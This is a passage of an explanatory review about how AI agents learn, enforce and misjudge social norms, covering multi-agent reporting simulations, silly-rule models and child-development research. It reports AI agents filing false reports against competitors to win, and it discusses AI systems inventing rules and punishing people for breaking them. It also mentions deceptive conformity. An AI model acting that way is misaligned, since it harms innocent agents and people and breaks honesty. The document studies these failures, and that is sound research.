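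Each agent's prompt listed the norms, such as a rule against deceptive advertising. In any round, an agent could report others by naming them and giving a reason. A banned agent could not take part in any later round, so it earned nothing more.

Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". The researchers made some by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They made others by prompting a model to win at all costs, and some of those prompts also suggested misusing the reports.

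At first, any report led to an immediate ban. Bad agents broke more norms and also misused the reports. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors, although their training had included nothing about reporting, and good agents were banned almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because an agent benefits when the others stop overfishing. Agents that the researchers had only told to win at all costs filed so many false reports there that the simulation collapsed within three rounds.

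The researchers then tried four ways of handling reports more carefully. In the first, a very small language model checked the target's last three rounds of actions against the norms before any ban. In the second, the system also banned anyone whose report failed the check. The other two tracked each reporter's reliability. An agent with v upheld reports and f rejected ones had a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

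A reporter's reputation starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the system runs a check once the score reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report is therefore enough to trigger a check, but after one rejected report the newcomer's reputation falls to 1/2, and its next report needs support from another reporter.

An agent could get around this by mixing true and false reports. The final version therefore makes each rejected report count more than the last, replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f). With k = 3, an agent with ten upheld and ten rejected reports has a reputation of 0.07, compared with 0.52 under the simpler formula.

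The researchers scored each method by tracking the share of norm-breakers and the share of compliant agents it had removed over the rounds. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better. The first three columns of results are for fine-tuned bad agents, and the last three are for agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reports.

| Method | Ads | Chatbots | Fishing | Ads, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
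|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also ban false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Use reputations | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reputations with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Banning false reporters worked best against agents determined to abuse the system. But it did worse than random removal with the fine-tuned chatbots, because it also bans honest agents that make a mistake or that the small checking model wrongly rejects. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent tested.

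These scores measure which agents the system removed, so they don't show that any agent behaved better for fear of a ban. An agent can't improve after a permanent ban, and the remaining agents saw only a list of banned agents without the reasons, so they had little to learn from. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that many agents don't remember earlier interactions and may not know that they have been sanctioned. Johnson's proposed system therefore restricts what sanctioned agents can do instead of relying on them to learn. It includes penalties that increase in steps, but the simulation never used them.

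Some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may also have been true. A separate, stronger model gave the verdicts used for scoring, but it missed some breaches, according to a still more expensive judge. In the chatbot setting, a single sentence of the prompt asked every agent to think about both its place on the leaderboard and reporting its opponent, which may have hinted that reports were a way to win.

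### Enforcing a norm that doesn't exist

The agents in these simulations knew which norms were in force because their prompts stated them. A learner that has to infer the norms will often be wrong, as Claude Opus 5 was in NormGym and the newcomer was in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation. A learner that only follows rules that don't exist mainly causes itself some needless detours, but if it also reports people for breaking those rules, everyone else has to take the detours too.

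The mistake can then sustain itself. People comply to avoid trouble, and a newcomer takes their compliance as evidence that the rule exists. The punishment may also persuade onlookers, as it seems to have done in Abbink and colleagues' experiment. Fear of retaliation discourages people from punishing each other, but it would not restrain agents like Ye and Steinhardt's, because nobody learned who had reported whom.

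Designers can reply that verification and graduated penalties limit the damage, and Ye and Steinhardt's results support this where the norms are written down. A checker with the full list of rules should reject most reports that cite an invented rule, and a few rejections are enough to remove most of the reporter's influence.

Household and workplace norms are mostly unwritten, however. A checker without a list of norms would have to infer them too, and if it is a copy of the reporter, it may well infer the same false ones. It would then uphold the reports, and ten upheld reports about a rule that doesn't exist would raise the reporter's reputation from 0.67 to 0.92. Checking also doesn't help against a real norm that is harmful. In Abbink and colleagues' game, a perfect checker would find that a player had contributed nothing and would let the punishment stand.

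Escalating penalties also become too harsh over time. With k = 3, an honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten has a reputation of 0.73 after ten reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000, so the system eventually almost ignores it. A simulation of 15 rounds is too short to reveal this. Designers could gradually discount old mistakes, as Johnson does with old evidence. For agents that break a norm rather than file false reports, Ye and Steinhardt tested no penalty milder than permanent removal, so their results can't show whether a warning would have been enough.

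An agent that has inferred a norm for itself should first ask whether the norm exists. Asking "Do people here keep phones off the table?" does little harm if there is no such rule. If the agent does correct someone, it should say which rule it has in mind and how it learned of it, so the other person can point out a mistake. Before anyone is banned, a person with authority over the place should confirm both that the rule exists and that somebody broke it.

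## Why arbitrary enforced rules can help a group

An AI system that invents and enforces a rule makes life harder for everyone around it. Yet people keep and enforce many rules with no apparent purpose, such as what colour to wear to a wedding or which hand to eat with. Two computer simulations suggest that such rules can help a group indirectly. In one, the rules give members information about each other, and in the other they give members practice at punishing.

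*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit. It calls a rule silly if following it has no such benefit, as with a rule that people must cover their heads in public. "Silly" refers only to the lack of direct benefit, and people who follow a silly rule may care about it deeply.

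An arbitrary rule isn't always silly in this sense. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, uses the example of two cars approaching a crossing with a traffic light. If one driver sees red and the other green, each does best to follow the signal as long as the other does, because the driver who sees red would crash by going and the driver who sees green would wait needlessly by stopping. The choice of colours is arbitrary, since engineers could have swapped them, but breaking the rule still causes accidents.

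Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their main example from ethnographers who lived among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow over a fire, including the feathers, which seems unnecessary. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A robot designed only to make arrows that fly well would skip the smoking and break the same kind of rule.

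### Information about who enforces

Suppose a villager is deciding whether to lend her tools to a neighbour. If he keeps them, she will need other people to take her side. She rarely sees a theft, so she has little direct evidence of whether they would. But she sees every day whether they object when somebody wears the wrong feathers, which gives her indirect evidence of whether they would also object to theft.

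Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a model. Each interaction randomly pairs two group members, one as the potential victim and the other as the bystander, and randomly selects a rule. An outsider, called a scofflaw, then keeps or breaks the rule. Some members are punishers, who always punish a breach when they are the bystander, and the rest never do. Punishers signal what they are in every interaction, which lowers their payoff by a small amount c. The scofflaw complies if the bystander is a punisher and otherwise breaks the rule.

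Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the scofflaw complies and loses 1 point if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of 0, and those who leave have no reason to return, because they learn nothing new outside. Ignoring the points lost to signalling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

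Members know all the rules but not the share of punishers. Each member's belief about that share consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers she has already met. Her estimate of the share is α/(α + β). She adds 1 to α when she meets a punisher and 1 to β when she meets a non-punisher. This is Bayes' rule applied to a beta prior.

The researchers varied the density d, the proportion of interactions that a silly rule governs. With d = 0.9, there are nine silly interactions for every important one. They fit these in between the important interactions, so that members don't have to wait longer for the ones that matter. To do this they replace the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, with

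γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

If γ and d are both 0.9, γ_d is 0.99, so the future loses less value with each interaction when interactions are more frequent.

Suppose a member starts out estimating that 60% of the group are punishers (α = 1.2, β = 0.8), but only 40% are. If she meets four punishers in ten interactions, her estimate falls to 5.2/12, or 43%, and she has reason to leave. Without silly rules, all ten interactions are important. She is the victim in half of them and loses 0.2 points on average each time, so she loses about 1 point while finding this out. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules (d = 0.9), only one of the ten is important, and she loses about 0.1 points getting the same evidence.

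The researchers also prove that when signalling is free, as the density d approaches 1, a member gains as much as she would if she had known the true share of punishers from the start. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to stay. As the density rises, she watches more interactions before deciding, but fewer of them are important on average. At a density of 0.99 she watches 10 interactions, of which on average 0.1 are important. At 0.9999 she watches 100, of which on average 0.01 are important.

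### Stable, shaken and failing groups

Signalling usually has a cost, so the researchers simulated groups of 100 members with different costs and densities, using 1,000 groups for each setting. Each member had, on average, one important interaction per time step.

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Starting α and β | What many silly rules did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident members, sound group | 60% | 30 and 20 | Made groups shrink and collapse more often, especially when signalling was costly |
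| Doubtful members, sound group | 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Helped groups survive if signalling was cheap |
| Doubtful members, too few punishers | 40% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Made groups collapse sooner if signalling was cheap |

In the first situation, members already have a good idea of the share of punishers, so they learn little from silly rules, and enforcing those rules still uses up points. An important interaction is worth 0.1 points on average to each member. When the density of silly rules is 0.9, a punisher signals ten times for each important interaction. If c is 0.02, the punisher loses 0.2 points by signaling and would do better to leave, but the other members rely on punishers for enforcement. In the simulation, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly at this value of c, while those with the fewest kept their size.

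The members in the second situation start with the same estimate of 60% but are less sure of it. Meeting one non-punisher lowers a member's estimate to 40%, whereas a confident member would have to meet 11 in a row before her estimate fell below half. Doubtful members may therefore leave a sound group after a little bad luck, and silly rules give them a chance to see that their bad luck was not typical. About 75% of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either dissolved or lost most of their members before stabilising. Silly rules reduced these losses but did not prevent them, since about a quarter of the densest groups dissolved even though membership was worth having.

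When too few members were punishers, most of the groups with the highest density of arbitrary rules collapsed after a few steps, while the others took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage, since members of such a group lose by staying. This assumes that punishers and non-punishers never change. A villager who notices that nobody objects to theft any more might start objecting herself, but she won't have time if the group breaks up at the first sign of trouble. Children also can't usually leave their families or nurseries.

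The model also assumes that the same people enforce both silly and important rules. If everyone in a village polices feathers but nobody minds theft, the villager with the tools will wrongly expect others to punish theft. Because the rule-breaker is an outsider, the model includes the burden of signalling a willingness to punish but leaves out the burden of obeying a silly rule, such as the work Awá men do when they smoke feathers over a fire.

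### Machines that ignore silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if many artificial agents joined a human group and didn't help enforce its silly rules. They leave the question open, but their model suggests an answer. Suppose 60% of the people in a group are punishers, and machines come to make up a quarter of the group. The machines would intervene against theft but never react to the wrong feathers. In interactions that involve only silly rules, just 45% of bystanders now act as punishers (60% of the remaining three quarters). People who judge the group by these interactions will conclude that membership isn't worth it, even though 70% of bystanders would defend them against a thief.

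People could avoid this mistake if they recognised the machines and left them out of the count. A machine that also enforced the silly rules wouldn't be much more informative, because its behaviour would show only how its designer had built it. The villager wants to know whether her neighbours would object, and she may not find out if a robot always objects first.

The researchers also warn that an AI system could make mistakes if it learns all rules the same way. Important rules tend to vary between places only for a reason, while silly ones can vary without one. A system that ignores this will predict too little variation in dress codes and too much in speed limits. When it can't follow every rule, it will also break important ones as readily as silly ones.

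### Practice at punishing

In the model above, members know from the start how to recognise and punish a breach. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied agents that begin with neither skill. They explain that a silly rule helps agents learn to punish, and this explanation would apply even if everyone already knew who the punishers were.

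The researchers used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train populations of 12 agents, each with its own neural network, and drew eight agents from a population for each episode of 1,000 steps. The agents move around a field and see the nearby part of it as coloured pixels. They start with random actions and have no built-in idea of a rule or a punishment. Berries of 24 colours grow so plentifully that agents don't need to compete for them.

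Eating a berry earns 4 points, but pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, every further berry is worth only 1 point to it. The agent can't see that it has been poisoned, and it has eaten many other berries in the meantime, so it is hard to work out which earlier action caused the loss. This is called a credit assignment problem. The loss is also only 3 points per berry, and with the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts for only about 37% of its size.

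In some Latin American communities, cooks add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize, and generally can't explain why except that it is the tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a serious disease called pellagra. Someone who left it out would fall ill much too late to connect the illness with a particular meal.

A taboo can solve the problem by attaching a quick penalty to the harmful act. When an agent in the simulation eats a taboo berry, it becomes marked, a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Any agent can fire a punishing beam at another, which takes 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives 35 points, and the mark disappears.

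| Target of the beam | Change for punisher | Change for target | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The group therefore loses 20 points even when the punishment is correct. A selfish agent gains on average from firing only if the chance that the target is marked exceeds 20/35, or about 57%. Firing at everyone loses points, so an agent has to learn to tell marked agents from unmarked ones, get close enough and aim.

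The group recovers the 20 points lost in a correct punishment only if the punishment prevents later poisoning. Poison reduces an agent's reward by 3 points per berry, so the punishment must preserve the value of about seven later berries to make up the loss. Making up for the punishment of an innocent agent takes about 18 berries.

The researchers compared three versions of the game: one with no taboo berries, one where only the poisonous berry was taboo, and one where the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo. The taboo on the harmless berry is a silly rule. Each time someone enforces it, the group loses 20 points and gains nothing directly.

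### What the silly rule changed

The researchers trained 15 populations of agents with the important rule alone and 15 with the silly rule added. With either set of taboos, the agents soon spent less time poisoned, while agents without any taboo didn't learn to avoid the poison. After the first stage of learning, groups with taboos also earned more than groups without rules, even after subtracting the rewards lost to punishment.

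The researchers divided training into ten time bins and compared the two conditions in each. The groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in bins 4, 5 and 6, with p-values of 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022. Because making ten comparisons raises the probability of finding a difference by chance, the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The advantage remains significant in bins 4 and 5 after the correction, but not in bin 6. The other bins show no significant benefit.

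The agents learned their skills in a fixed order. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, since that lost them points. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, and the number of punishments rose. They began to leave taboo berries alone only after this, because breaking a taboo carries no penalty until the others are good at punishing it.

Köster and colleagues argue that this order explains the benefit. Chasing an agent and aiming at it take the same skills whichever berry it ate, so an agent that practises on the silly rule gets better at enforcing the important one. Compliance doesn't transfer, because an agent has to learn to avoid each taboo colour separately. Agents with two taboo colours saw more breaches early on, and punished more of them, than agents with one. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many were off limits.

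If practice is what matters, populations that punish more early in training should suffer less poisoning later. This was true of populations with only the important rule, where the correlation was −0.79. Among populations with the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which is not statistically significant with 15 populations (p = 0.15). It may be weaker because those populations were so similar, with nearly all of them punishing a lot early and rarely being poisoned later.

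This correlation could arise for other reasons. A population that learned faster in general might both punish more and avoid poison sooner, and agents in a shared field constantly affect each other. The researchers therefore tested agents individually. They saved copies of each agent at 20 points during training and placed each copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. They then counted the steps, up to 30, until the copy ate the berry or fired the beam. The agents did not learn during these tests.

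Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked agent more quickly than those trained with the important rule alone. In the tests, early punishing correlated negatively with later eating of the poisonous berry, at −0.86 with the important rule and −0.46 with the silly rule (p = 0.085). This rules out the possibility that agents avoided the berry only because of what others were doing at that moment, but not a general difference in how fast populations learn. The test room also never contained an unmarked agent, so a quick punishment could come from an agent that recognises marks or from one that punishes anybody.

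The experiment lacks a comparison that isolates the effect of practice at punishing. The third version of the game has twice as many taboo colours, so agents have more breaches to punish, but its rule is also different. The researchers could instead have given agents more chances to punish breaches of the important rule, for instance by planting more poisonous berries, or trained them separately to hit marked targets. If either worked as well as adding the pointless rule, the group would have needed more practice but not that rule.

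### How robust the benefit is

A preprint of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), gives a second reason for the benefit. Some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately but later went back to firing at innocent agents. No population with the silly rule did this. The researchers note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning, so the silly rule may partly compensate for a weakness of the training method that people don't share.

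In the preprint, the researchers also varied the game. They expected a silly rule to help more in larger groups, where agents see more breaches and don't have to chase as far, and in harder games with more berry colours or a longer delay before the poison takes effect. The benefit tended to change in the expected direction in all three cases, but not steadily. For example, it was greatest with eight players, the standard number, rather than with ten.

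In every variation, they measured earnings during the period of training when the advantage had appeared in the standard game. A population that learned more slowly in a harder game might have benefited later, and one that learned quickly might have benefited earlier. The results therefore support the claim that the size of the benefit depends on the setting, but they are weaker evidence of how the setting changes it.

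It is easier to understand why the advantage disappears late in training. Once agents can punish well, further practice helps them little, but they still lose reward each time the silly rule is broken. The researchers add that agents may have avoided poison partly by moving more cautiously, which would also lead them to collect fewer berries.

What happens after that depends on the mechanism. If a silly rule helps by giving people information about whether others enforce, it could remain useful for as long as they have reason to doubt this, because the information goes out of date when members come and go. If it helps by giving people practice, it is useful mainly until the group is competent. A steady flow of newcomers may not prolong the need for practice, because they would join a group of skilled punishers and could learn quickly to comply even without the silly rule.

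### From berry fields to people

Köster and colleagues fixed the taboos in advance and rewarded punishers with a large number of points, but a real group has to produce both the taboos and the rewards itself. Somebody who tells off a stranger for queue-jumping earns no such reward and may get an angry reply. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown how punishment gets started. They suggest that groups may punish members who fail to punish, or that victims may reward people who help them retaliate.

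Another limit of the simulation is that enforcers don't have to learn to recognise breaches of each taboo separately, because the game changes the offender's colour in the same way for both. A teacher practised at stopping pupils from wearing caps indoors won't thereby be able to recognise a plagiarised essay. She may have learned to raise a matter calmly, or to expect support from colleagues, and that could carry over. But enforcers have to learn to notice breaches of each norm separately, just as people have to learn to comply with each one.

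The agents also learn far less efficiently than people. They never copy one another and learn to avoid a berry only from their own rewards and losses. Köster and colleagues list conformity and deliberate teaching as other ways people learn socially, but leave them out of the model. A three-year-old may pick up a norm from a single demonstration, before anyone has punished her for anything. A learner like that doesn't need a group of skilled punishers before she can comply. The agents respond only to incentives, whereas people may also obey out of respect for rules, because others expect it, or out of concern for others' welfare, according to *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025).

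Other kinds of simulated agent don't need the practice that silly rules provide either. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents comply because the designers built in a penalty for breaking norms the agents believe in. Their useful norms raised the group's total reward and kept the apple fields from drying out. A silly rule can provide useful practice only where compliance depends on punishment by other agents who are still unskilled at it.

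Groups of AI agents trained by trial and error may meet both conditions. But drilling the agents on invented breaches before deployment is easier for designers than using a silly rule. The drills end once the agents are competent, whereas a rule that a group has learned to enforce may be hard to remove. Language-model agents can already write a clear rebuke, so the case for practice is even weaker for them.

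### Other reasons for pointless rules

A silly rule can raise earnings in a simulation, but Köster and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why human societies have so many silly rules. An evolutionary explanation would have to show that groups with silly rules did better than other groups, and that this outweighed the advantage of members who let others carry the burden. Punishment can also keep almost any rule in place, including a harmful one, so a rule's survival is weak evidence that it helps anybody.

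One rival explanation treats arbitrary rules as group markers. A distinctive way of dressing or greeting shows who belongs, which helps people find partners who share their expectations. Keeping a tiresome rule might also show that somebody is likely to keep useful ones. On this account, the rules should be easy for strangers to see and differ most between neighbouring groups that need to tell each other apart. A ritual that nobody outside the family knows about would be a poor marker, though it could still give the family practice in following and enforcing rules.

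Another explanation is that silly rules are by-products of faithful copying. People depend on many inherited practices whose reasons they don't understand, such as adding ash to maize. Someone who skipped every step without an obvious purpose would sometimes skip one that prevents disease, so copying the whole recipe is safer, even if some steps are useless. Over-imitation in children fits this account well, as does their protest when a puppet leaves out a useless step. In related work reported in ASU News' *New research* (2025), evolutionary anthropologists found that in some situations tradition matters more than payoffs in maintaining norms.

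If copying is the main explanation, silly rules should be most common where causes are hard to see, as in cooking and medicine, and rarer where people can check the result. If practice or information is the main explanation, they should be common wherever breaches are frequent, visible and easy to punish. Dress codes fit the second pattern better, but they would also make good group markers.

Köster and colleagues object that both rival accounts leave it unclear why societies have so many burdensome, useless rules, when they would do better with few. This objection is weaker against the copying account, because a group can't limit its useless rules if its members don't know which ones are useless.

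Several of these explanations can apply to the same rule. A rule about feathers might begin as a copied habit, come to mark who belongs, and then persist partly because it shows whether people still care about rules in general. A simulation can show only that such an effect is possible, so historians or anthropologists would need to look at when a group adopts or drops the rule to separate the effects.

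### Later work with artificial agents

Some of the same researchers have since studied related questions. Vinitsky and colleagues simulated agents that learn from public sanctions, without an experimenter supplying the list of taboos, but did not compare groups with and without an extra silly rule. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) compared simple learning agents in environments with and without an "altar", a form of what they call normative infrastructure, to see whether it helps agents cooperate stably.

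Research on language models has mostly used arbitrary rules as test material. Neither NormGym nor the debates with a hidden rule test whether a community benefits from such rules. Wynn and colleagues describe silly rules as essential to the stability of a normative system, but the simulations don't support so strong a claim. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, confident groups did better without silly rules.

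Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced, alongside a norm that everybody enforced. Newcomers copied both, and those that followed the norm most reliably also copied the most habits. Components designed to pay attention to sanctions reduced the copying of habits only somewhat. These findings matter for extending either mechanism to language models.

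The researchers then limited each answer to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of them, such as beginning with a sonnet, so that copying a habit left less room for the answer. They told the newcomers about the limit, so a newcomer that understood what was enforced should have dropped the sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used in the added component, both compliance with the norm and accuracy on the exam questions fell by more than half.

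Wynn and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 experiment in which preschoolers copied useless steps less often when copying had a downside. Children aren't always so selective, as the race against the orangutan puppet showed. Still, a group of agents that copies everything is a poor fit for the practice mechanism, because if all of them adopt the silly rule as soon as they see it, there will be hardly any breaches to punish.

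The agents' compliance would also be weak evidence of enforcement. A newcomer who sees every agent begin with a sonnet can't tell whether they expect a penalty for not doing so or are copying one another. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related point that societies of language-model agents can behave the same way but have different underlying expectations, which affect how stable the group is. To test the information mechanism in such a group, researchers would have to ask the agents what they expect others to punish, before and after some bystanders ignore a breach of a silly rule. They could then check whether the agents become less willing to rely on the group in matters that affect their rewards.

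### Whether children show either effect

Nobody seems to have tested either mechanism directly in children. Hardecker and Tomasello's experiment on protest comes closest to testing the practice mechanism, but the children watched an adult instead of practising, and the researchers didn't test the berry simulation's prediction that practice with one norm makes a learner better at enforcing another.

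*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines a similar question about transfer, namely whether people who see others punish certain violations infer general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations. This would be transfer by observation, and it concerns how much people think they should punish, whereas the berry agents have to learn how to punish at all.

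Children also develop these abilities in a different order from the agents in the simulation. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children's early enforcement builds on their early compliance. Much of this enforcement may simply be a matter of being friendlier towards people who act in the usual way, because familiar behaviour feels good and unfamiliar behaviour is uncomfortable. If that is right, practising one norm should do little for another, because children have to become familiar with each one separately. In the simulation, punishment has to come first because all the agents start out as novices together. The two orders aren't strictly in conflict, since a child joins a family in which the adults already know how to object when someone breaks a norm.

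To test whether practice at enforcing rules helps, researchers could teach three-year-olds a silly rule, such as wearing a paper hat at the table. One group would correct a puppet that kept forgetting its hat, a second would watch an adult correct it, and a third would play with a puppet that always remembered. All the children would then see a different puppet take more than its share of some stickers. If the first group protested more than the second, practice would have helped more than watching. The researchers would also need to include a puppet that shares fairly, because children who have just spent ten minutes correcting one puppet may object to whatever the next one does.

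A test of the information mechanism could have children watch a group of puppets either object to a missing hat or let it pass. Each child would then choose whether to leave a favourite toy with that group while a known thief was nearby, or lock it in a box and play without it. Children who take enforcement of the hat rule as a sign that a group enforces its other rules should be more willing to leave the toy with a group that objected. A third group that objected to missing hats but had earlier ignored a theft would test whether children can tell when the sign is misleading.

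## Telling harmful norms from harmless conventions

A group could use the same frowns and protests to enforce a harmless rule about paper hats and a harmful rule that nobody may play with the new girl. A learner who adopts whatever the group enforces will adopt both. Psychologists have long argued about whether young children learn this way, and researchers now ask the same about AI systems.

### Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?

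Piaget and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children see all rules alike, as something adults impose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg thought that children between about two and a half and six take "wrong" to mean little more than that an act is usually punished, and that they learn to separate morality from convention only later.

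Elliot Turiel, Kohlberg's student, doubted this. He and collaborators such as Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and Melanie Killen developed social domain theory, which holds that children think about morality and convention in different ways from early on. Turiel's test starts with a short story about a familiar kind of misbehaviour. The researcher asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or at another time. The child also explains why. Typical answers look like this:

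| Question | Hitting another child for no reason | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| What if the teacher said it was allowed? | Still wrong | Then it's fine |
| What about a school in another country without such a rule? | Still wrong | Fine there |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts | There's a rule, or you'd get into trouble |

Many studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s found this pattern. They compared harmful acts, such as stealing and breaking other people's things, with breaches of convention, such as chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name. Most children distinguished the two kinds by their fourth birthday. Their answers count against Kohlberg, because if they had taken "wrong" to mean only "punished", they would have judged hitting acceptable when the teacher allowed it.

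However, the early studies used clear cases. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), a paper by critics of the theory, notes that the moral examples almost always had an obviously harmed victim. The studies therefore show that children distinguish clear moral violations from clear breaches of convention, but not how they would classify a mixed case such as pushing into a queue.

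A judgment can count as moral on the test and still be mistaken. Someone who thinks it is wrong for girls to go to school, in every country and whatever the government allows, gives the moral pattern of answers. Researchers can use the test to learn whether a person treats a norm as moral or conventional, but not whether the norm is good.

Turiel's question about hitting is about the harm done when somebody breaks a rule. To find harmful norms, a learner has to ask whether following a rule does harm. A rule against playing with the new girl, for example, hurts her when children follow it, and a child who breaks it is being kind to her. A learner could pass Turiel's test perfectly and never ask this second question about the rules of its own group.

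### Harm without a victim

The main challenge to Turiel came from the anthropologist Richard Shweder and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They argued that his definition of morality, in terms of harm, justice and rights, fits non-Western cultures poorly because people there treat many more kinds of act as moral violations. In 1993 Haidt and two colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that offend but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car has killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, treated such acts as moral violations rather than breaches of custom.

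Social domain theorists can reply that people who condemn the family may see a victim where the researchers saw none. Someone who believes that eating the dog dishonours its spirit may agree that harm is wrong and disagree only about who is harmed. This reply is plausible in some cases, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a defender can usually find some belief about harm that would explain a condemnation. It also makes harm a less useful criterion for engineers, because a machine would have to decide whether spirits can be harmed before it could tell which norms are harmful.

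Even physical harm is acceptable in some contexts. Schmidt and Rakoczy's example is that people may hit a sparring partner in a boxing ring but not a colleague in the office. The difference is that the sparring partner has consented, which a camera wouldn't detect.

### Children who judge the rules

Turiel, Killen and the psychologist Audun Dahl think that children evaluate norms as well as acquire them. On their view, a child who sees someone crying after being hit can work out that hitting is wrong without an adult punishing it. If so, the child has grounds for rejecting a rule that hurts people, even one that adults enforce. Social learning accounts put more weight on what children learn from parents and other important people.

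The interviews partly support Turiel's side. A four-year-old who says that hitting would be wrong even with the teacher's permission is disagreeing with an imaginary teacher. But she faces no consequences for doing so in an interview, and might find a real teacher harder to contradict.

Children's unprompted reactions are better evidence. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, three-year-olds object when someone destroys or steals another person's property, and young children protest when someone shares things out unequally. As they get older, they accept an unequal split if one person has earned more or needs more, but not if that person only wants more. They also consider whether an offender had a choice. In one line of research, children held back from protesting when someone did harm under constraint, but still protested fairly often when a constraint led someone to make a mistake in a sorting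 game. A learner who only matched acts to penalties would have no reason to treat these two cases differently.

Peers can test this judgment more severely than a puppet can. Engelmann, Herrmann, Rapp and Tomasello reported in 2016 that young children sometimes do the right thing even when their peers behave selfishly. By contrast, the four-year-olds with the picture books repeated their classmates' wrong answer in more than a third of trials. They had little reason to resist, because a wrong answer about a toy animal hurts nobody, whereas going along with selfish peers leaves somebody worse off. But children resist selfish peers only sometimes, and selfish peers don't necessarily punish anyone who shares. A child might find it much harder to share in a group that punished sharing.

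Children also misjudge which norms are binding. Dahl and Schmidt reported in 2018 that preschoolers, unlike adults, treat instrumental norms as categorical imperatives, which apply whatever a person wants. An adult would say that you should pick the pen that works if you want to write, while a preschooler may think you should pick it even if you don't. This fits Schmidt and Rakoczy's observation that children apply norms of rationality, like moral norms, to insiders and outsiders alike. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that ineffective and harmful acts may seem similar to children because neither is wrong merely by arbitrary agreement.

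Children can therefore distinguish between norms, but not fully. A preschooler may object as firmly to someone using the wrong pen as to someone hitting, although only hitting hurts anyone. So a machine that learned from children's protests couldn't take their firmness as a sign of harm.

### Learners that go by the penalty

Kohlberg's description of young children was inaccurate, but it fits the simulated agents well. Each of Vinitsky and colleagues' agents has a classifier that predicts whether the group will zap what the agent sees, and the classifier's training doesn't depend on the group's reasons for zapping. If the agents had started by zapping anyone who cleaned the river, the same rewards would have taught newcomers to zap cleaners too. In the berry simulation, other agents could earn as many points for punishing an agent that had eaten a harmless berry as for punishing one that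 had eaten a poisonous berry.

People can also learn bad norms from punishment, as the wasteful contributions in Abbink and colleagues' game suggest. But people usually already have other standards, which these simulated agents lack.

Tests of normative competence don't measure this weakness because their rules are arbitrary by design. One norm in Li and colleagues' NormGym requires agents in orange shirts to sit at the top left. This is harmless on a grid, but if shirt colour stood for race, it would be segregation. A model would get the same score for obeying either rule. Wynn and colleagues warn of a related danger, that models able to blend into a community could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier.

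### What language models can distinguish

Unlike the simulated agents, language models learn from human writing, and people have written a great deal about both cruelty and table manners. The models should therefore be able to tell some harmful acts from merely odd ones before they join any group.

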